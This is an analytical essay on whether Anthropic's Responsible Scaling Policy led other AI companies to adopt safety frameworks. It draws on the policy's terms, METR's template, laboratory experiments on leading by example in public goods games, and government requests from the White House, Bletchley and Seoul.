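# Anthropic's race-to-the-top strategy as a test of leading by example

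## The claim that Anthropic's safety policy led its rivals to write their own

Anthropic, the American company that trains the Claude family of AI models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 that tied the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards. Two of its main competitors, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, later published broadly similar policies, and other companies did so after them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve developers with such a policy. Each company has its own name for the document, but the general term is "safety framework".

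Anthropic says its safety policy helped lead rivals to write their own. It calls the wider idea a race to the top, meaning competition that pushes companies to match each other's safety practices rather than weaken them. Anthropic's leaders think AI could be very dangerous and build it anyway, partly because of the effect they expect to have on other developers. If that effect is large, having a careful company among the frontier developers (those training some of the most capable models) makes the whole industry safer, but if it is small, the company has mostly added another competitor. Much of the testimony about whether the strategy works comes from Anthropic and people close to it, who have an interest in the answer.

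### The policy of September 2023

The RSP was about catastrophes that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic (2023) had in mind events that, for example, kill thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It left misinformation, bias and other everyday harms to its other safety work.

Anthropic loosely based its policy's structure on the US government's biosafety levels, the graded rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a tier of required safeguards. A model needs the next tier once it reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the current safeguards no longer suffice. ASL-1 was for plainly harmless systems, such as a program that only plays chess. Anthropic placed its then-current model, Claude 2, at ASL-2, the tier for models that show early signs of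 dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to help an attacker much in practice.

Either of two abilities would put a model in ASL-3. The first was giving people substantially more help with a catastrophic attack than they could get from search engines and textbooks. The second was an early ability to copy itself and operate without human help, which Anthropic defined as a 50% success rate on a list of test tasks. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

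The ASL-3 safeguards were demanding by the standards of 2023. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic needed security good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that even a state could steal them only at significant expense. Before anyone inside or outside the company could use the model, world-class experts had to try to get seriously dangerous help from it and fail.

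All this depended on noticing in time that a model was approaching a threshold. Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method, and at least every three months. It intended the tests to leave a sixfold margin of effective compute, wider than the gap between tests, so that they would flag a model while it was still somewhat short of dangerous.

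Anthropic would stop training if a model triggered a warning before the safeguards were ready. It wrote that following the scheme "implies that we commit to pause" scaling, or to delay the release of new models, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement to the British government, Anthropic called this pause commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

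It is less clear how binding the policy was. The board could amend it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of Anthropic's governing bodies. There was also a narrow emergency exception, meant for situations such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, not for ordinary commercial rivalry. In a footnote, Anthropic also ruled out using competitors' dangerous models as an excuse, reasoning that other companies' risks did not make its own acceptable. Read literally, the RSP obliged Anthropic to hold back even while its rivals went ahead. That would make it a case of leading by example in a demanding sense, where a company acts first and visibly, at some disadvantage to itself, so that others may choose to do the same.

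Anthropic told the British government that it would like all frontier developers to adopt safety policies like its own, and gave this as a motive for publishing it. In a later version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic hoped to provide "a prototype for other companies" and described its approach as "exportable". It aimed to set an industry standard and offer something useful to regulators.

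### Where the idea came from

Anthropic was the first company to adopt a policy of this kind, after announcing in March 2023 that it planned to make such commitments. It did not come up with the idea alone. In the RSP, Anthropic described its commitments as "in the spirit of" a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano and a group called ARC Evals were developing, and thanked the group for substantial advice. It also mentioned emerging government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US. ARC Evals, then a project of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, became the independent organisation METR in December 2023.

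A week after Anthropic's policy came out, METR published its own explanation of the idea, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). According to METR, a good policy names the dangerous abilities that would make further scaling unsafe (limits) and the protective measures needed to contain them (protections). It also explains how the developer will catch early warnings (evaluation) and whether the developer is prepared to pause if protections fall behind (response). Finally, it gives outsiders some way to check that the developer keeps its word (accountability). METR credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content.

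METR's template was looser than Anthropic's policy on one point. METR worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed on. It therefore suggested that a developer might keep scaling if it thought the risk from others' scaling was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. This is an early competitor clause, a provision that lets a developer change its safeguards in response to what rivals do. The emergency exception in Anthropic's 2023 policy was much narrower. Rivals therefore had at least two models to copy, and only Anthropic's made a unilateral pause hard to avoid.

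Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR, thinks the looser reading is correct. In a podcast interview recorded in July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said the intent was to push companies to develop safeguards faster and to give regulators something to work from, and was never to promise a pause regardless of competitors. He said the project began in 2023, when he was talking with Christiano and METR and they sensed "some energy at AI companies to be seen as responsible" and to make voluntary commitments that would show it. They tried to design a commitment that would do some good and that companies might accept, and then advocated for it.

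Karnofsky was well placed to know what happened, but he is not neutral. In October 2023, Karnofsky (2023) wrote in *We're Not Ready* that he had spent much of the previous few months helping to get such policies adopted. He also disclosed in the post that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He was then at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and a profile on METR's website, *Holden Karnofsky*, describes him as an unpaid adviser. By the time of the interview he worked at Anthropic. His recollection is more credible, though, because it casts some doubt on his employer's claim. If several companies were already inclined to make commitments, and outsiders were offering them a template, some might have produced a safety framework even if Anthropic had not.

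A shared adviser could explain why the companies' documents look alike, but the record of which companies METR and Karnofsky approached is thin. In its 2023 post, METR wrote only that it had consulted "several parties", and its footnote points to a California state senator, a British minister and Anthropic, the only company named. According to *Scaling AI Safely*, a paper from the Federation of American Scientists, ARC Evals helped Anthropic write the RSP and had also tested Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4 before release. In February 2024, METR's home page listed Anthropic and OpenAI as its current partners. METR has since added Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon to the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, without dating each partnership. METR's founder also has personal links to two of these companies. According to *Beth Barnes*, METR's profile of her, she previously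 worked with DeepMind's chief scientist and at OpenAI, where she helped develop safety targets.

So METR had a working relationship with OpenAI at about the time OpenAI was writing its framework, and one with Google DeepMind at some point. Testing a company's model is different from advising on its policy, and none of these sources shows METR proposing the idea to either company. But such proposals were part of METR's work. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), a podcast interview, Barnes described its policy work as recommending what safeguards should follow from which test results, and how AI companies or governments might build policies around that. METR had also said in September 2023 that it was realistic to hope for more than one developer to adopt a reasonably strong policy within "a few months". It may have been counting on Anthropic's example, its own conversations,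 or both.

### What Anthropic claimed in February 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic issued the third version of its RSP and, in the announcement, assessed the policy's first two and a half years. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the RSP "did encourage other AI companies to adopt somewhat similar standards", and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months of the policy's original announcement. Anthropic is cautious about how alike the policies are but quite firm that its own encouraged the others. The support for this causal claim is that the rivals' policies came later and resemble Anthropic's.

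Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already released detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), an earlier edition of the survey.

In the same passage, Anthropic also claimed that some companies had installed filters against bioweapons requests "in a similar vein" to its own, and that the principles behind the industry's voluntary standards, including the RSP, had helped to inform early AI policy. It cited California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice, all of which start to require developers to write and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk.

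Influencing rivals was one of four things Anthropic had hoped for in 2023. It now called these hopes its theory of change and judged how each had turned out.

The first concerned Anthropic itself and did not depend on influencing other companies. The RSP was supposed to be an "internal forcing function" that would make staff treat important safeguards as conditions for training and launching a model. Anthropic judges that this worked. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it developed better classifiers, which are programs that scan users' messages and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost.

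Anthropic had also hoped to start a race to the top. Other companies would introduce similar policies, and these would become voluntary industry standards or be written into law. Anthropic considers this a success, based on the evidence just described.

Anthropic had also hoped to build more consensus about risk. When a model crossed a capability threshold, the company would put safeguards in place and take its evidence to other companies and governments to persuade them to act too. By its own account this mostly failed, although there was "some of this effect". The thresholds turned out to be blurry. In biology, its models began to pass most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and those results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that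 more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic installed safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

The last hope was about the most capable future models, which would need safeguards that one company could hardly provide alone, such as protection against the best state hackers. Anthropic had expected governments to see the danger by then and help to coordinate. It says that they have moved slowly and that safety has made little headway at the US federal level. It also cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic gave these difficulties as its reasons for restructuring the policy. The new version drops the pause commitment, the most demanding part of the original example, and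 Anthropic withdrew it in the same document in which it claims success for the race to the top.

### How the example is supposed to spread

The February announcement barely explains why a rival would follow. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the race to the top as showing that responsible practices are possible and then using "market-like forces" to induce others to adopt them.

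The force Amodei describes in most detail is recruitment. Anthropic becomes known for some responsible practice, X, and a sought-after candidate with several offers chooses Anthropic partly because of it. Amodei then asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Those companies learn that they are losing people they wanted to hire because they lack X, and he reports that they "almost without fail" become much more interested in X once a few candidates have said this. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky adds that the leader might be able to keep this up because, if the best people prefer the company that puts the most effort into safety, their talent helps offset the resources that effort uses.

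The story is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of people. Amodei's evidence is his own experience. He says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many came because of some such practice, but he doesn't specify what X was or name a rival that changed course. Becoming "interested" in a practice is also less than adopting it. The pressure would probably work best for things a job candidate can see from outside, such as a published safety policy. The quality of a company's internal security is much harder for an applicant to judge.

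Customers and the press are a smaller part of the account. Amodei says a similar dynamic "sometimes" operates there, but gives no example.

Published research can spread safety practices without putting any pressure on competitors. Once Anthropic has developed a safety technique and published it, a competitor can use it without repeating the work. Amodei describes this as part of the plan on which he founded the company, but Karnofsky gives the examples. He says that constitutional AI, a method of training a model against a written set of principles, and the deliberate training of a model's character have spread throughout the industry. He also notes the objection that these methods spread because they make AI more useful, so companies would have wanted them anyway. His better example may be Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a defence against users who try to trick a model into giving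 forbidden help. The hard part, he says, is getting such a system to work and making it cheap enough that other companies could easily adopt it.

Amodei thinks people underestimate these effects because they happen implicitly and in a decentralised way. He may be right, but this also means the effects leave few traces, since a company that rewrites its safety policy after losing a recruit has no reason to announce why.

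### What the claim could mean

Anthropic and its supporters move between claims of quite different strength, and readers can easily take evidence for a weak one as support for a stronger one.

The most modest version of the claim is that rivals published documents because Anthropic had published one. The remark about "broadly similar frameworks" is an example. Checking it requires the documents' dates and texts, and some idea of what else led the rivals to write them.

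The claim that rivals changed what they do is bigger than the claim that they wrote policies, because a company can publish a framework that describes tests it was already running, or make promises it later drops. A change in conduct would mean tests, security measures or delays that would not otherwise have happened. Anthropic's remark about other companies' bioweapons filters is relevant to the bigger claim, because a filter costs money to run and sometimes annoys paying customers.

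The most ambitious claim is Amodei's, that a company run in this way could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which Anthropic did not exist. Copied safeguards support that claim, but if Anthropic's own models have sped up the competition, that counts against it. Amodei acknowledges this drawback, writing that the race to the top works better for the company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

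## How to tell a leader's influence from coincidence

The leadership effect is the difference between what followers did and what they would have done without the leader's example. Nobody can rerun 2023 without Anthropic's policy, so what other AI companies would have done without it is always a guess. Economists can measure the difference in the laboratory by running the same game with and without a leader.

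### Leaders in the laboratory

The usual set-up is a public goods game. Each member of a small group receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter enlarges the pot and shares it equally among the players, whatever each gave. A token in the pot returns less than one token to the person who gave it but more than one to the group, so the group earns the most if everyone gives all their tokens, but each player earns more by keeping their own. In the version with a leader, one player gives first and the others see the amount before they choose. A follower who cares only about money should still give nothing.

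Güth, Levati and colleagues (2007), in *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, found that groups contributed more when they had a leader. Groups of four played sixteen rounds. Each player had 25 tokens a round, and each token put in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every player. According to figures in Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2021), in *Leading-by-Example*, a meta-analysis that includes the experiment, players contributed 40.2% of their tokens without a leader and 52.4% with a fixed one. Leaders contributed 61.1% and their followers 49.5%. Those averages imply that followers earned about 33.6 tokens a round, more than the 31.0 that players earned in groups without a leader, while leaders earned slightly less, about 30.7.

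Other experiments find no gain from having a leader. Gächter and Renner (2014), in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, had 96 students at the University of Erfurt play ten rounds in groups of four, with 20 tokens a round and the same return of 0.4. Groups without a leader gave 10.24 tokens per player on average and groups with a leader gave 9.64, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet followers did respond to their leaders. When a leader gave more in the first round, followers expected more of each other and gave more themselves. But they gave somewhat less than the leader did, and the leaders cut back over time.

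I think of this as the most useful result for judging Anthropic's claim, because it separates two things that look alike from outside.

 Followers can track a leader closely while the group as a whole gives no more than it would have given without one.

Gächter and Renner also asked players in every round how much they expected the others to give. After the first round, each extra token from the leader raised a follower's expectation of the other followers by 0.37 tokens, while each extra token those followers had given in the previous round raised it by 0.52. If AI companies behave similarly, later adopters may have cared more about what OpenAI and Google DeepMind did with their frameworks than about what Anthropic did next.

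Across the literature, the average effect is positive but modest. Eisenkopf and Kölpin pooled 14 studies, 11 of which had a comparison without a leader, and found that a leader raised giving by 11 to 13 percentage points, measured as a share of what players could give. Followers again gave less than their leaders. In another meta-analysis, *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, Eichenseer (2023) found that followers gave about 79% as much as the leader.

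### Why anyone follows, and when moving first backfires

Some followers are willing to give if others do, and the leader has shown that at least one other person will. *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership* (Hermalin, 1998) offers an explanation that works even for selfish followers. Suppose the leader knows better than the others how worthwhile a joint task is, and wants them to work hard whether or not it is worthwhile. They have good reason to ignore what she tells them. But if she works hard herself, they can infer that the task is probably worth the effort, because hard work is a burden she would have less reason to take on if it weren't.

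Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, tried to separate the two explanations. Each player in a pair chose between taking 40 pence and making a contribution that paid both players 0, 30 or 60 pence, each equally likely. When only the leader knew the amount, letting the follower see the leader's choice raised total contributions by about half. When both players knew it, letting the follower see that choice made no significant difference to the total.

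The revealing case is the 30-pence contribution, which benefits the pair but costs the giver 10 pence. When both players were informed, followers copied a leader's contribution a third of the time, exactly the rate at which a leader breaks even. They never contributed after a leader had declined. Since most leaders did decline, followers contributed in only 9% of these games, against 27% when they could not see the leader's choice. The evidence for signalling is mixed, though. In a more complicated game, *Leadership in Teams* (Meidinger and Villeval, 2002) found that leadership worked more through reciprocity than through signalling.

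If Hermalin's mechanism matters among AI companies, Anthropic's example should most influence those that think Anthropic knows something they don't. Its closest rivals train similar models and can run similar tests, so they may learn little from its example about how dangerous the models are. They could still learn that a safeguard is affordable. A published policy is a fairly weak signal because it takes little effort to write, and a delayed release is a stronger one.

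Moving first can even reduce total contributions. Varian (1994), in *Sequential Contributions to Public-Goods*, analysed selfish players who each value a public good enough to contribute to it, but who have less reason to contribute the more somebody else has already given. A first mover can therefore give little and leave the next player to contribute. Another version of the paper, *Sequential Provision of Public Goods*, shows that the total may fall if the player who values the good most goes first, and stays the same if the player who values it least goes first.

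Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods*, found a milder version of this in the laboratory. Pairs gave 14.3 tokens when both players moved at once and 10.2 when the player who valued the good most moved first. The theory predicted a larger drop, from 15 to 6. Second movers often punished a stingy first mover by giving less than was in their own interest, but they were reluctant to reward a generous one.

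Varian's argument could apply to Anthropic's strategy through crowding out, where one company's effort gives the others a reason to do less. The part about giving little and leaving the rest to others does not fit the strategy. Crowding out seems most likely for published safety research that rivals can reuse. It is less likely for safeguards on a particular model, since a filter on Claude doesn't block dangerous requests to another company's system.

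### A worked example

Take the game that Gächter and Renner used, with four players, 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 tokens to every player for each token given. A leader who gives all 20 tokens gets 8 of them back, so the example costs her 12. Suppose that each of the three followers gives a share *m* of their 20 tokens because of what she did. Her return from the followers is then 3 × 20*m* × 0.4, or 24*m*, and her net gain is

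24*m* − 12.

The example pays for the leader only if *m* is more than one half.

The words "because of what she did" are essential. Suppose each follower gives 12 tokens after seeing the leader give 20. That looks like an *m* of 0.6 and a gain of 2.4 tokens for the leader. But if each follower would have given 8 tokens anyway, the example caused only 4 of the 12. The true *m* is 0.2, and the leader has lost 7.2 tokens. An observer who saw only the final contributions would mistake this loss for a gain.

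The measured size of a leader's influence also depends on what it is compared with. A line fitted to Eisenkopf and Kölpin's pooled data puts followers' giving at about 9% when a fixed leader gives nothing and about 77% when the leader gives everything. That gap of 68 points seems comfortably above one half. But players in groups with no leader gave 38% on average, which is only 39 points below the 77%. The comparison is rough, because the studies differ in group size and returns. For Anthropic, the first baseline would be a company that conspicuously refused to write a safety policy. The second would be no example at all, which is the baseline needed to measure the leadership effect.

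A leader might reasonably accept a loss. When *m* is 0.2, the leader loses 7.2 tokens but the four players together gain 19.2, and a company that cares about the world's safety could be content with that. Even if nobody follows her, the group gains 12 tokens.

### How AI companies differ from players in a laboratory

Leading by example may do less good in AI than in the laboratory when nobody follows. In the laboratory, a leader's gift never makes a follower stronger at her expense. If Anthropic delays a model, some of its customers may go to a competitor, which then has more money to train its next model. If no other company copies Anthropic's restraint, the most careful company could end up smaller, with the overall risk about the same or worse.

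The small number of frontier developers is probably an advantage, since each can watch the others closely. Eisenkopf and Kölpin found that the benefit of having a leader shrinks as groups grow, from roughly 17 points in groups of three to almost nothing in groups of six, though I would give this little weight.

The groups of six came from only two studies, and their players already gave 68% and 77% without a leader, so there was little room for improvement.

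Players in laboratory experiments usually have equal endowments and stakes, while AI companies differ widely in revenue and in how much a delay would hurt them. In one of the 14 pooled studies, players benefited unequally from the pot, and having a leader raised giving only from 36% to 43%. Most of these experiments also chose the leader at random, whereas Anthropic volunteered, and a company may volunteer to lead when others are already inclined to do the same.

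The payoffs are also much less clear. Players know what a token in the pot is worth, but developers disagree about how dangerous their models are, and Anthropic's own biology tests were ambiguous. A rival that does not follow may be taking advantage of Anthropic's caution, or it may think the caution is unnecessary.

A player in a public goods game cannot take back a token they have contributed, but a company can rewrite its safety framework, which is partly a promise about future conduct. Anthropic did this when it dropped its pause commitment.

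Finally, AI companies face pressure from outside the group. *Leadership with Individual Rewards and Punishments* (Gürerk, Lauer and Scheuermann, 2018) found that rewards and punishments raised giving more than a leader's example did, and that the example added nothing when the leader could also reward or punish. In the experiment the leader held that power, whereas in AI governments and customers hold most of it. Still, the result suggests that a leader's example may add little where outside pressure is strong.

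### Other reasons for companies to act alike

Gächter and Renner warn that in real life people may behave alike because they face the same circumstances, which makes it hard to attribute their behavior to anyone's example. AI companies faced several such shared circumstances when they began to write safety frameworks.

Governments were asking companies for commitments. If several companies receive the same request, they will produce similar documents at about the same time, and the first to answer will look like a leader. The best evidence for this explanation would be a government request that came before the documents and asked for what they contain.

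Advice from METR, which worked with several of the companies, is another possible common cause. That advice would not easily explain a feature that appears in both Anthropic's policy and a rival's but not in METR's template.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its success shocked the whole industry. It brought in money and users, and it made politicians, journalists and the companies' own staff take powerful AI more seriously. Any company might have responded with a safety policy. The shock explains why so many companies acted in the same period, but it does little to explain why their policies took the same form.

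Large companies can take months to draft and approve a policy, so a framework that appears shortly after Anthropic's may already have been in preparation. In that case, Anthropic's example may only have brought publication forward by weeks or months.

A company may also publish a framework mainly to look responsible. In that case, Anthropic's example could well have caused the document, because it set the standard by which others would be judged. But the example would be a poor explanation of any change in conduct, because a company that wants a good reputation has reason to copy the visible parts of the framework and leave out the expensive ones.

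These explanations can all be partly true, and some of them may depend on Anthropic's example. If officials asked every company for a safety policy because Anthropic had shown them one, the government's pressure was partly an effect of that example. That would still count as influence, though by a longer and less certain route than the one Anthropic usually describes.

### How policies spread

Political scientists have a similar problem when neighbouring states pass similar laws, as do researchers who study why firms adopt the same practices. They commonly distinguish four processes: learning, competition, imitation and coercion.

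In learning, a company adopts a policy after seeing that it worked well elsewhere. It will probably keep the parts that worked, change those that didn't, and perhaps wait for results before acting. In competition, a company acts to avoid losing something to a rival, as in Amodei's story about job candidates. This favours practices that outsiders can see. In imitation, a company copies the leader out of respect or because everyone else seems to be doing it, without much interest in whether the policy works. It is likely to adopt the leader's language with little of the substance. In coercion, somebody with power requires the policy, and companies adopt it around the deadline whether or not they admire the leader.

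The first three can all produce a leadership effect, but they are not equally valuable. A company that has learned that a safeguard works has a reason to keep it when attention moves elsewhere, while an imitator may not. Coercion produces a leadership effect only if the leader's example helped bring about the requirement.

### Five questions for each case

No single piece of evidence can separate these possibilities, but the following questions narrow them down.

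1. Who moved first, and by how much? A follower cannot have copied something it had not yet seen or heard about. The date on which work began is better evidence than the date of publication, though companies seldom disclose it. A short gap is ambiguous, because it fits both a quick response and a project that was nearly finished.

2. What else was pushing the follower? If a government request, a new law or a scandal came just before the move, the example has to explain something that the other pressure does not. The case for influence is stronger when companies under the same pressure behaved differently and the ones most exposed to Anthropic's example went further.

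3. What does the follower say about its reasons? A rival that credits Anthropic is giving up some credit of its own, so its word is worth more than Anthropic's. Silence proves little either way.

4. How similar is the content? Shared aims are weak evidence, since any policy on catastrophic risk will probably mention biological weapons and testing. Unusual details are better, such as the same thresholds, the same testing intervals or the same odd gaps, provided that they did not come from METR or a government.

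5. Did the follower take on the costly parts? Those include paying for security, blocking some legitimate users along with the dangerous ones, and holding back a model that is ready to sell. A follower that accepts such costs without being forced to, and keeps accepting them after they begin to hurt, has changed its conduct as well as its paperwork.

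## What governments asked of AI companies, from voluntary pledges to law

Governments began asking AI companies for safety promises two months before Anthropic published its RSP. They kept asking while Anthropic's rivals wrote their own frameworks, and by 2026 some governments had made such documents compulsory. Government pressure is therefore the most obvious alternative explanation for the rivals' frameworks, unless officials got the idea from Anthropic.

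### The White House pledges of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from the American privacy group EPIC, lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the eight pledges in full. The companies promised to have insiders and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. They also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and publish a report on each major new model. The other pledges covered labelling AI-generated sound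 and images, research on harms such as bias, and using AI against problems like cancer and climate change.

The pledges about particular models applied only to future models that were more powerful overall than any already on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended to keep the pledges until regulation covered much the same issues. Eight more companies joined on 12 September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), published that day, called the commitments a "bridge to government action".

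The eight promises lacked the central mechanism of a safety framework. A company had to test its models, but it did not have to decide beforehand which results would be too dangerous, what safeguards it would then need, or whether it would stop. It could have kept every promise and still released a model that showed alarming capabilities in testing, as long as it reported the results.

The pledges do overlap with the RSP in the dangers they single out. In the red-teaming pledge, Anthropic and other companies promised the White House to look at whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to obtain, and whether it can copy itself. Those are close to the two abilities that put a model in ASL-3 under the RSP, which Anthropic published two months later. Anthropic probably didn't get the idea for the RSP from the pledges, since it had said in March 2023 that it planned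 to make commitments of this kind.

Still, Anthropic adopted its policy under the same government pressure as the rest of the industry. The pledges don't explain why it went further. Six other companies made the same promises on the same day, and none of them published anything like the RSP that summer.

### Britain's request before the Bletchley summit

The British government was meanwhile preparing an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It opened formal talks with countries and AI companies on 4 September 2023, according to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement. One of the summit's five objectives was to discuss what individual organisations should do to make frontier AI safer. The minister made the statement on 19 September, the day Anthropic published the RSP.

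That month the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a press release of 27 October, dates her request only to "last month", so it may have come shortly before or after the RSP. Her request can hardly have caused the policy, which Anthropic had been planning since March, but it could have affected the timing, because a company with a nearly finished policy had a good reason to publish it before the summit.

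Donelan's request covered nine areas. Six came from the July pledges, and two more were about preventing misuse and controlling what goes into training data. The remaining one, which the government listed first, was "responsible capability scaling". Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published their answers on 27 October, and a companion UK government page also lists Inflection.

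On the same day, the UK government released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), guidance on what a good answer might contain. Under responsible capability scaling, a developer would assess a model's risks before building it and again before releasing it. It would set "risk thresholds" in advance and commit to specific safeguards at each one. It would also prepare to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were in place, for example by warning customers that they might lose access. It would tell governments and other AI companies how it assessed risk, and let outsiders verify that it followed its own policy.

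None of this was compulsory. Officials called the guidance a "potential menu" and wrote that they were not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies. Donelan had asked the companies only to describe what they did. But a company with nothing to report under the first heading would have a visible gap in its response a week before its executives met heads of government.

Those executives came from firms including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the summit's second day. Donelan reported to the House of Commons a week later. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records that she counted an agreement on testing models before release as an achievement. She also told MPs that the government had "secured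 the publication of the main AI companies' safety policies", thereby ensuring "a race to the top". This is Anthropic's phrase, although it is also a stock phrase in British politics. Donelan was using it to claim credit for her own department, so her account was as self-interested as Anthropic's.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit, in Seoul. On its opening day, 21 May 2024, they announced that 16 organisations had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included all seven companies from the first White House announcement. The others were xAI and IBM from the United States, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu.ai from China, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

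Each signatory promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the commitments as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It also had to explain how the company would keep risks below those thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risk down.

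Read literally, that last promise is a pause commitment with no exception for what competitors do. It is stricter on this point than METR's 2023 template, which let a developer keep scaling in some circumstances if others were rushing ahead.

In other respects it is loose. Each company chooses its own thresholds, which it may define by a model's abilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or how people will use the model. Companies should take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments, but need not follow it. They may change their approach later if they publicly explain why. The text contains no penalties and doesn't appoint anyone to check compliance.

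Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety promises, thought the commitments unusually good anyway. He summed them up in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) as a promise "to make responsible scaling policies", and thought that only a promise to adopt one specific policy would have been better. He worried that people mostly noticed whether a company had a policy, and that hardly anyone read the existing policies or checked whether companies followed them.

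The Seoul deadline made little difference to companies that already had a framework. Companies had to publish one only "where they have not done so already", according to the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs, Google DeepMind only a few days earlier. The other thirteen had now promised two governments in writing that they would publish by a set date, and more organisations had joined them by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). If one of these companies published its first framework around the time of the French summit, its promise in Seoul is enough to explain it. Anthropic's example may have influenced the company's decision to sign, but that is a separate claim and much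 harder to show.

### Whether the RSP shaped what governments asked for

Officials asked for much more after September 2023 than before it. The table compares the three official texts with the RSP.

| Element | White House pledges, July 2023 | RSP, September 2023 | UK guidance, October 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of risk assessment |
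| Thresholds set in advance | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards fixed for each threshold | No | Yes, up to ASL-3 | Yes | Developer explains how it will choose them |
| Stopping if safeguards are not ready | No | Commitment to pause | Preparations to pause | No development or deployment, "in the extreme" |
| Warning before a threshold | No | Sixfold margin of effective compute | Lower "buffer" thresholds | Monitoring of how close a model is |
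| Numbered safety levels | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fixed testing interval | No | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months | No | No |

Governments did not ask for thresholds, matching safeguards or pausing in July, but they asked for all three in October. Anthropic's was the only company policy of this kind to appear in between. British officials also wrote in their press release that several companies were "already putting into action" responsible capability scaling. Only Anthropic had published a full policy by then, so it must have been one of the companies they meant.

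Donelan's use of the term also supports this. In *UK tech secretary aims for deal over AI safety ‘smoke alarm’*, a Press Association story, Landi reported that she hoped for an agreement with companies on "something that we call responsible capability scaling". She compared it to a smoke alarm, meaning that companies would look for risks and decide beforehand how to respond. The story has no exact date, but it mentions the government's announcement that the summit would focus on frontier AI. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023), which covers that focus, came out on 25 September. If that was the announcement, she spoke roughly a week after the RSP appeared.

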